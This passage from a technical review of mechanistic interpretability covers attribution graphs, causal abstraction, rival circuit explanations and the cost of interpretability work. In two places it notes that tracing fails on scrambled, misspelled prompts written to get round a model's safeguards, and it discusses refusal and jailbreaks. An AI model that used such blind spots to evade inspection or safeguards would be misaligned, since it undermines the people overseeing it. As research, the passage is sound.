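| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
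|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains. Error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained. A graph of 55 nodes leaves out a good part of the computation.

The steps between training and this point are automatic. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they promote, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Automatic labels sometimes provided a starting point, but the researchers found human labels more reliable, and no automatic grouping method was good enough for all their purposes.

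Human labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, the researchers checked how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, a feature they had labeled as being for any sum ending in 5 was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most concepts have no such complete list of cases, so similar mistakes would be harder to find.

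### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues used the 30-million-feature transcoder to draw the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They sorted the important features into a few groups. The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital" and others that respond to words for a capital city in several languages. The "Texas" group combines features for different Texas-related subjects, such as the state's law and government. No single feature in the group simply means "Texas", and the group's name is a human judgement about what its features have in common in this prompt.

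Two further groups, "say a capital" and "say Austin", are named after the tokens they promote. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but its main effect here is to raise the logit of "Austin". The paths through the graph run as follows:

1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
2. Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
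3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the logit of "Austin", partly through direct edges and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.
4. A shortcut runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

To test these paths in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues first fixed the names and groups, then suppressed one group at a time. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, while the "say a capital" features changed little. The model's leading answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), both capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the leading answers were no longer capitals.

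### Replacing "Texas"

In the more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for another place. They found the replacement features by drawing graphs for similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland.

| Features added | City in the similar prompt | Strength | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
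| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A memorised ending for the Dallas sentence could not produce "Constantinople", so the later layers must be able to use a representation of a place to find its capital. The edits had to be stronger for places other than US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a computation about states.

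The edits set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activation, a value they can never take on their own. *Circuit Tracing* explains that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. The swap therefore shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes to "Austin" in an ordinary run compared with the shortcut.

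Some of the apparent confirmation is also automatic. In these experiments, the researchers compute the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so only later layers respond freely. With attention frozen as well, a direct edge such as "Dallas" to "Texas" will almost always pass the test, because the edit applies the same linear weights that produced the edge. Effects further along the path, especially on the model's answers, provide the real evidence.

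The same method can find causes that occur well before the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the probability of "habit" as the last word rose from 19% to 95%. When they let the model rewrite the line, it produced "a powerful habit". They found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

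### How well the graphs predict edits

The Dallas and rabbit prompts are examples that worked. The same researchers ran broader tests in *Circuit Tracing*. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

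These results support using the graphs to choose which features to test first, but not to predict the size of an effect. Holding the edited layers fixed also guarantees some of the agreement, as with the direct edges above.

A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same edit in both and measured how the activations differed from an unedited run. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got worse with every layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. Larger transcoders reconstructed the original activations more accurately, but they didn't improve the agreement and were slightly worse in some respects. Low reconstruction error evidently doesn't ensure that a transcoder responds to edits as the original does.

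The path from "Dallas" to "Austin" spans several layers, so one would expect poor agreement, but the edits produced the predicted answers. This may be partly because the case studies used an easier test. They changed whole groups of features, checked mainly whether effects went in the right direction, and typically used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. I think this makes the Dallas graph credible as an outline of the main steps, but not as a measure of how much each step contributes. The stricter test also froze attention in both models, so it could not detect errors caused by freezing.

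### Where the method fails

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms, which represent computation the graph doesn't explain, have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. Text like this is rare in the transcoder's training data, so the method is weakest on the kind of prompt someone might write to get round a model's safeguards.

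Attribution graphs don't show why the model attends to a particular part of the prompt. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter next to 1945 without showing how the model picked 1945. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that mark the correct option, and editing them showed that they strongly influenced the answer.

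*Circuit Tracing* proposes to explain attention by attributing its scores to pairs of features. An attention head compares the vector $x_i$ at the current position with the vector $x_j$ at an earlier one. If each vector is a sum of feature directions *v* with strengths *a* and *b*, the score splits exactly, apart from a constant scaling factor:

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \left( v_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_n \right)$$

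Each term pairs one feature at the current position with one at the earlier position. In the example, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". As with DePass, there are soon too many combinations to examine. Several heads may also act together, so the terms for one head can be misleading. Even a complete list of terms would explain only the score. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because the model converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

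Attribution graphs contain only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch these features off but the model does not know the answer. The graph will not show this suppression unless someone adds the inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires a good idea of what to compare.

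**Long prompts.** At 235 active features per token, a prompt of 10 tokens has 2,350 active features and almost 2.8 million pairs of them. Many pairs cannot be connected, since a feature affects only later layers and the same or later positions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10,000 times as many pairs. For longer prompts, the researchers can start from the answer and compute edges only for the features that seem most influential so far. This makes the graph practical to compute, but it treats every unexplored feature as unexplained.

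The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder explains more of the computation, but its narrower features make it harder to see that two prompts rely on the same concept. Researchers can compensate by grouping features by hand, but they have to do so separately for each graph.

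### Features shared between languages

Other groups have begun to use the method on models that anyone can download. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts in different languages, and whether it develops them only if its training data is mostly English.

The researchers trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the data, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They also trained a 12-layer model on data with no English, and four 4-layer models on translated children's stories. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B served as a comparison. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, because a mostly English sample would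 have produced mostly English features.

For each feature *f*, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its active text sequences that were in language *l*, and from this a multilingual score:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally common in all five scores 1. A feature split evenly between French and German would score 0.43.

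In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, and so did Llama. The 4-layer models did not show this pattern, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth to develop it.

A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, but not that it has a meaning they share. It could respond to commas, for example. The attribution graphs provide better evidence because they include only features that influence an answer. Harrasse and colleagues built them with the open-source library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). They kept the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the edges that account for 95%. For prompts such as "Winter,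 spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the graphs typically ran from language-specific features through multilingual groups in the middle layers to language-specific features near the output. Graphs for small grammatical words such as determiners stayed mostly within one language.

Harrasse and colleagues also traced part of the models' weaker performance in Arabic to how text is split into tokens. The tokeniser often broke Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of all five languages. The layers up to layer 3 then mainly reassembled these words, whereas in other languages those layers could process meaning.

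To test how the model chooses its output language, they edited a small set of very common features in the last layers, which let them suppress one language and substitute another. This result supports the last stage of the account, in which late features turn a shared representation into words of a particular language. An edit like the Texas swap, made to the same feature in prompts in several languages, would test whether the shared features in the middle layers carry the meaning.

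Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture and does not depend on English being dominant. The model trained without English is good evidence that English dominance isn't required. The evidence that the architecture is responsible is weaker, because all the models they compared are transformers that learned to predict text in several languages, and the shared features could come from that training task as much as from the architecture.

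## Is there only one correct causal explanation?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with California's and got "Sacramento", they confirmed a prediction that follows from one explanation, but the same prediction could also follow from a different one. Researchers have looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search completely and in real language models, and they have usually found many. How much this matters depends on what counts as a correct explanation, and the most precise definition in use is causal abstraction.

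### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. The algorithm describes the network correctly if it gives the same answers to ordinary inputs and if changing one of its steps always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. We take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 7 as the source input. In this algorithm, *a* + *b* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Putting the 9 into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, we run it on both inputs, copy the activations that we think hold *a* + *b* from the source run into the base run, and see whether it outputs 12. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where we use an algorithm to predict the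 result.

A different algorithm that computes *b* + *c* first gives the same answer to every ordinary sum. But *b* + *c* is 12 for the source, so swapping in that value gives 1 + 12 = 13. The two algorithms therefore make different predictions about swaps.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which both give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

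### Finding what to swap

The value we want to swap may not sit in any single neuron. Suppose our adding network has two neurons, with

$$n_1 = \tfrac12(a+b+c) \qquad n_2 = \tfrac12(a+b-c)$$

and its output is $2n_1$. Then $n_1 + n_2$ equals *a* + *b*, and $n_1 - n_2$ equals *c*.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | 8 | 1 | 16 |
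| Base, with neuron 1 from the source | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Base, with neuron 2 from the source | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Base, with $n_1 + n_2$ from the source | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron fails to give 12. Swapping the sum of the two neurons while keeping their difference succeeds.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically. It multiplies the activation vector by a rotation matrix *R*, swaps the first *k* coordinates of the result, and rotates back:

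$$h' = R^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1 \ldots k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1 \ldots d} \end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent adjusts *R* over many pairs of inputs so that the network's output after the swap gets closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

In the original method the researcher has to choose *k*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns *k* as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. They compared four algorithms that would all solve this task:

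| Intermediate value in the algorithm | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The whole range, as a single value | 0.72 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the top two algorithms matched it about as well as one could expect. Random rotations scored about 0.5 for those two and 0.6 for the others. An alignment trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51, and another still worked when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". When the network had random weights, IIA reached 69% at some positions, barely more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero in the tests on changed instructions.

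These checks make it likely that Alpaca compares the price with the limits. The top two algorithms do not conflict, because the second includes the step in the first. Wu and colleagues add that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that the network stores each value along straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we replace the rotation with any reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

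1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

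The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. The activations still determine the whole input, so the map can recover *a*, *b* and *c* from them, compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and return an activation that makes the remaining layers produce it. This works as well for *b* + *c* as for *a* + *b*. As with a very flexible probe, a perfect score then reflects what the map can compute, and we can't infer from it which steps the network takes.

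Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by testing networks that cannot do the task. The task was indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. A sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia language models they tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. With a small reversible neural network as the alignment map, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes, and matched perfectly when the models had random weights.

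The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most complex map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

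The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. On a simpler task, IIA for one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When the training and test sentences used different names, the complex map scored low on the test sentences because it had fitted the training names. Wu and colleagues' tests on new instructions would expose this kind of failure.

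### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof above, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps also have a problem. Its thought experiment involves a model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. One number in the model's activations determines whether the verb will be singular or plural. Another number records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and no later layer uses it.

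Let the gender number be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the verb number be −0.5 for both, where a negative verb number means singular. As in the method that worked for the adding network, we swap the sum of the two numbers and keep their difference. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", and the difference for "man" is −0.5. Putting the sum for "woman" into the "man" run gives a gender number of 0 and a verb number of +0.5, so the model produces a plural verb. The swap wrongly suggests that the model derives the verb's number from the subject's gender.

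Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the alignment map links the two. They prove that a linear map can always link them if the inputs form tight groups that are far enough apart, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the subject's gender appeared to control the number of the verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for a much more plausible feature, the "carry" in two-digit addition. Swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their map did this reliably in some layers, while plain rotations did not.

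However, removing the two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The model may use the two coordinates slightly, or other parts may compensate for their loss, but it still adds well without them. The same information about carrying could also steer the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. Both results count strongly against the carry explanation, even though it passed the swap test on held-out sums.

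The adding network shows why such cases can be hard to judge. Its output is $2n_1$, which doesn't depend on neuron 2. If we deleted neuron 2, every ordinary answer would still be right, but the swap of *a* + *b* would no longer work. From the same arithmetic, one could conclude that the network never uses *a* + *b* separately, because neuron 1 already holds half the total, or that it stores *a* + *b* and *c* along two perpendicular directions and then reads their sum.

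Researchers have had this argument about real models. Makelov and colleagues called swaps that exploit unused directions "interpretability illusions", and some of the researchers behind DAS replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* proposes asking whether the two linked directions are causally unrelated in the model, though it says this is hard to define. Gender and verb number in English are clearly unrelated, but the criterion gives no obvious answer for the two neurons of the adding network.

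### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, came close to doing so for some very small networks. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

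- (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)
- (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The first began with the network. They tested every possible circuit, or subset of the network's neurons and connections, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every assignment of logical operations to neurons that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

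In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the most widely used causal test could not show which algorithm the network ran or where.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

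XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get right. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has vastly more components that could form them. Some results suggest that harder tasks leave fewer explanations. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, up to four. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

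### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph in which edges carry information from one attention head or MLP to another, and searched for small sets of edges that could perform a task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

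For the task with two names, a circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, out of about 32,500, both gave the right name every time. They had only 96 edges in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

Those 11 edges could still do the task with over 90% accuracy, and a chain of just three edges achieved 86.7%. No single edge in the chain was essential, since removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more. But with all three removed, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, although it did find one for each order of the names separately.

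Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. But their search may be assembling new circuits that can do the task instead of finding the ones the model relies on. It can choose any of 32,500 edges, and setting the others to zero puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. One of the paper's own comparisons supports this suspicion. With a different search method, the two least similar circuits shared only 6% of their combined edges when the goal was to choose the right name, but 34% when the goal was to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The stricter goal ruled out many of the alternative circuits, but many remained.

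Checking every circuit in GPT-2 one by one is infeasible, because its 32,500 edges give $2^{32{,}500}$ possible selections. Some problems with many candidates have shortcuts, but Méloux and colleagues cite results from complexity theory by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham for the claim that listing every circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable. They suggest that explanations may remain underdetermined for this reason. Such results limit what we can find out about rival explanations, however many there are.

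### Twelve neurons at a time

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose only 12 neurons for each question so that all 4,096 subsets could be searched. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify the main character (Simba) before it can answer (Scar). For this question, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

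In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". It worked for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing random neurons never worked. But the whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that was enough had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

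These alternatives were rarer when the model was confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where this margin was below 4, but in 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. With a margin of 4.5, any five neurons change the answer, so the 12 contain two such groups with no neurons in common. With a margin of 7.5, it takes eight, and any two groups of eight must share at least four neurons. The real effects were close to additive, so a confident answer may seem to have a unique cause simply because it takes more neurons to change it.

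Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without representing the relevant concept. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. These activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular city.

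### More than one list of features

Attribution graphs have another source of rival explanations, because the training process that produced their features could have produced different ones. Suppose a model's activations record whether a review is positive or negative and whether it is about food or films, with the four properties represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. A sparse autoencoder could learn one feature for each property, in which case every review would activate two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn one feature for each combination, such as "positive and about food", in which case every review would activate a single feature at strength √2, or about 1.41.

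Both lists have four features and rebuild the activations perfectly. The usual sparsity penalty favours the combinations, although none of those features stands for "positive". In more complicated cases, different lists can have almost the same loss, so two training runs that start from different random numbers may produce different features.

Heap and colleagues, cited by Joshi and colleagues, found that automatic tests of interpretability can give high scores even to random structure. Training on pairs of texts that differ in only some concepts can narrow down the possible lists of concepts. Under suitable conditions, a method of this kind provably recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. But if topic and sentiment always change together in the training pairs, training cannot separate them.

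### What an experiment on refusal can establish

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's ladder of causal questions to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association.** If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, we can read refusal from that layer, but the layer may not cause it.
- **Intervention.** If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal on the prompts we tested. The same edit may fail on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards.
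- **Counterfactual.** Suppose a particular jailbreak has already succeeded. We can ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt, and the answer explains only that run.

None of these results would show that we had found *the* refusal mechanism, because we would also have to rule out the alternatives. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. A typical case is a paper that patches some components and then calls them "the circuit" for a behaviour.

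### Choosing among the explanations

Restricting the alignment maps is the most direct response to the theorem about arbitrary algorithms, and the Pythia experiments show that it helps. But it relies on an assumption about how the network stores information that nobody has established in general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Tests on new inputs also help. They exposed the maps that had merely memorised names, but missed the parasite feature for carrying, which took an ablation and a close look at the geometry to find.

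Another response is to accept a class of explanations and report what its members have in common. Chen and colleagues favour something like this, and Joshi and colleagues add that the acceptable size of the class depends on the purpose. Knowing a group of directions that together govern tone may be enough to steer a model towards politeness, but editing one fact without disturbing others requires separating the individual directions. Two circuits with few edges in common might still support the same step in a semantic trace, such as the model identifying Texas before it outputs Austin. Chen and colleagues compared edges, so their results don't show whether their rival circuits also differ in meaning. The two algorithms for XOR do differ in meaning, because they use different intermediate steps.

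One can also judge an explanation by its predictions, without requiring it to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, and Méloux and colleagues see this as a possible model for interpretability. However, explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. The two algorithms for adding three numbers agree on all ordinary sums but give different answers when someone swaps an intermediate value. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to relying on practical success, because success supports a prediction about new cases only if the tests have ruled out the explanations that would fail there.

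Prediction still seems the best of these standards, provided that the predictions concern interventions nobody used to find the explanation. The Dallas trace does fairly well by that standard, because it predicted the effects of swapping in other places. But any explanation in which a representation of the place leads to its capital would predict the same effects, whichever features and connections are involved. The swaps are therefore much stronger evidence that the model can use Texas as an intermediate step than they are for any particular graph of how it does so.

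## What does the interpretability bottleneck consist of, and how large is it?

Before researchers could swap Texas for California, they had to train a transcoder, draw a graph and work out what its features meant. The interpretability bottleneck involves naming the features, covering enough of the computation with them, paying for the computing and checking the result. For the explanation to be of practical use, researchers also have to be able to change the model's behaviour with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. No single number measures that gap, but recent studies give figures for each kind of work.

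### Naming the features

A researcher takes one to two hours to name and group the features of one attribution graph by hand, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), programs increasingly find the relevant components of circuits, but explaining them still largely requires people.

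Attribution graphs are large even for small models. A short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, typically gives a graph with 600 to 5,000 features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The paper's method groups features by how they respond to extra prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similarly worded prompts about them. Fixed rules then label each feature by where it is most active. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph was active at the word "is". In the extra prompts it was also active at "the" and "as", so it was not simply detecting "is". It was most active at the "the" before "capital city", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

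To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified the groups for another, as in the Texas experiment, but without freezing attention. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer:

| Question | Labelled groups | Most influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
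| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

These are best-case figures because, for each pair of answers, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They searched over strengths for the control features too, so the labelled groups clearly capture something the controls lack. But the labels alone don't predict which combination will work.

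Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from written descriptions like those in the test. In another test, the language model had to pick out the texts that activate a group's features. It scored 82% with both kinds of group, against 50% for guessing.

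The automatic labels also identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Suppressing the features for that step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. The method does not use information about where each feature is active or which features it influences, though people use both when they read a graph. Patel and colleagues tested only one model and one annotator.

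They then labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. A second language model chose ten for people to review, and two of those were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Labelling a graph for a simple factual prompt now costs cents and no longer takes hours. The arithmetic result suggests that this won't hold for computations whose steps are hard to recognise from example texts.

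### Covering the computation

Feature names are of limited use if the named features account for only part of what the model does. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with a published human annotation of the same graph. Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features in the graph. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through the named features.

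| Annotation | Named features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Almost half of the influence bypasses the 458 features, though they presumably cover more than 21 features would. This prompt is one of the most studied in the field.

Part of the shortfall arises before anyone names the features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the transcoders captured about 70% to 80% of the variation in the MLP outputs. The replacement score was about 0.8, so error terms carried roughly a fifth of the influence. Training directly for a higher replacement score gave unstable and noisy results, so the library trains transcoders to reduce reconstruction error instead. All these scores take the attention weights as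 given.

### Paying for compute

Cross-layer transcoders are expensive because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. For Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Such a transcoder needs 16 encoder matrices, one per layer, and 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoder matrices. Each matrix has 65,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 134 million, which gives

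$$(16 + 136) \times 134 \text{ million} \approx 20 \text{ billion}$$

The tool for reading the model is therefore many times larger than the model, which has about 1 billion parameters. The number of decoder matrices also grows with the square of the number of layers, so a model with 80 layers would need 3,240 matrices.

Training took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, using 300 million tokens of text. That is affordable for a university group, but storing the activations for those tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, and its rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

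Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) that training is done once for each model, whereas exact causal tests take more compute with every component tested.

### Checking the result

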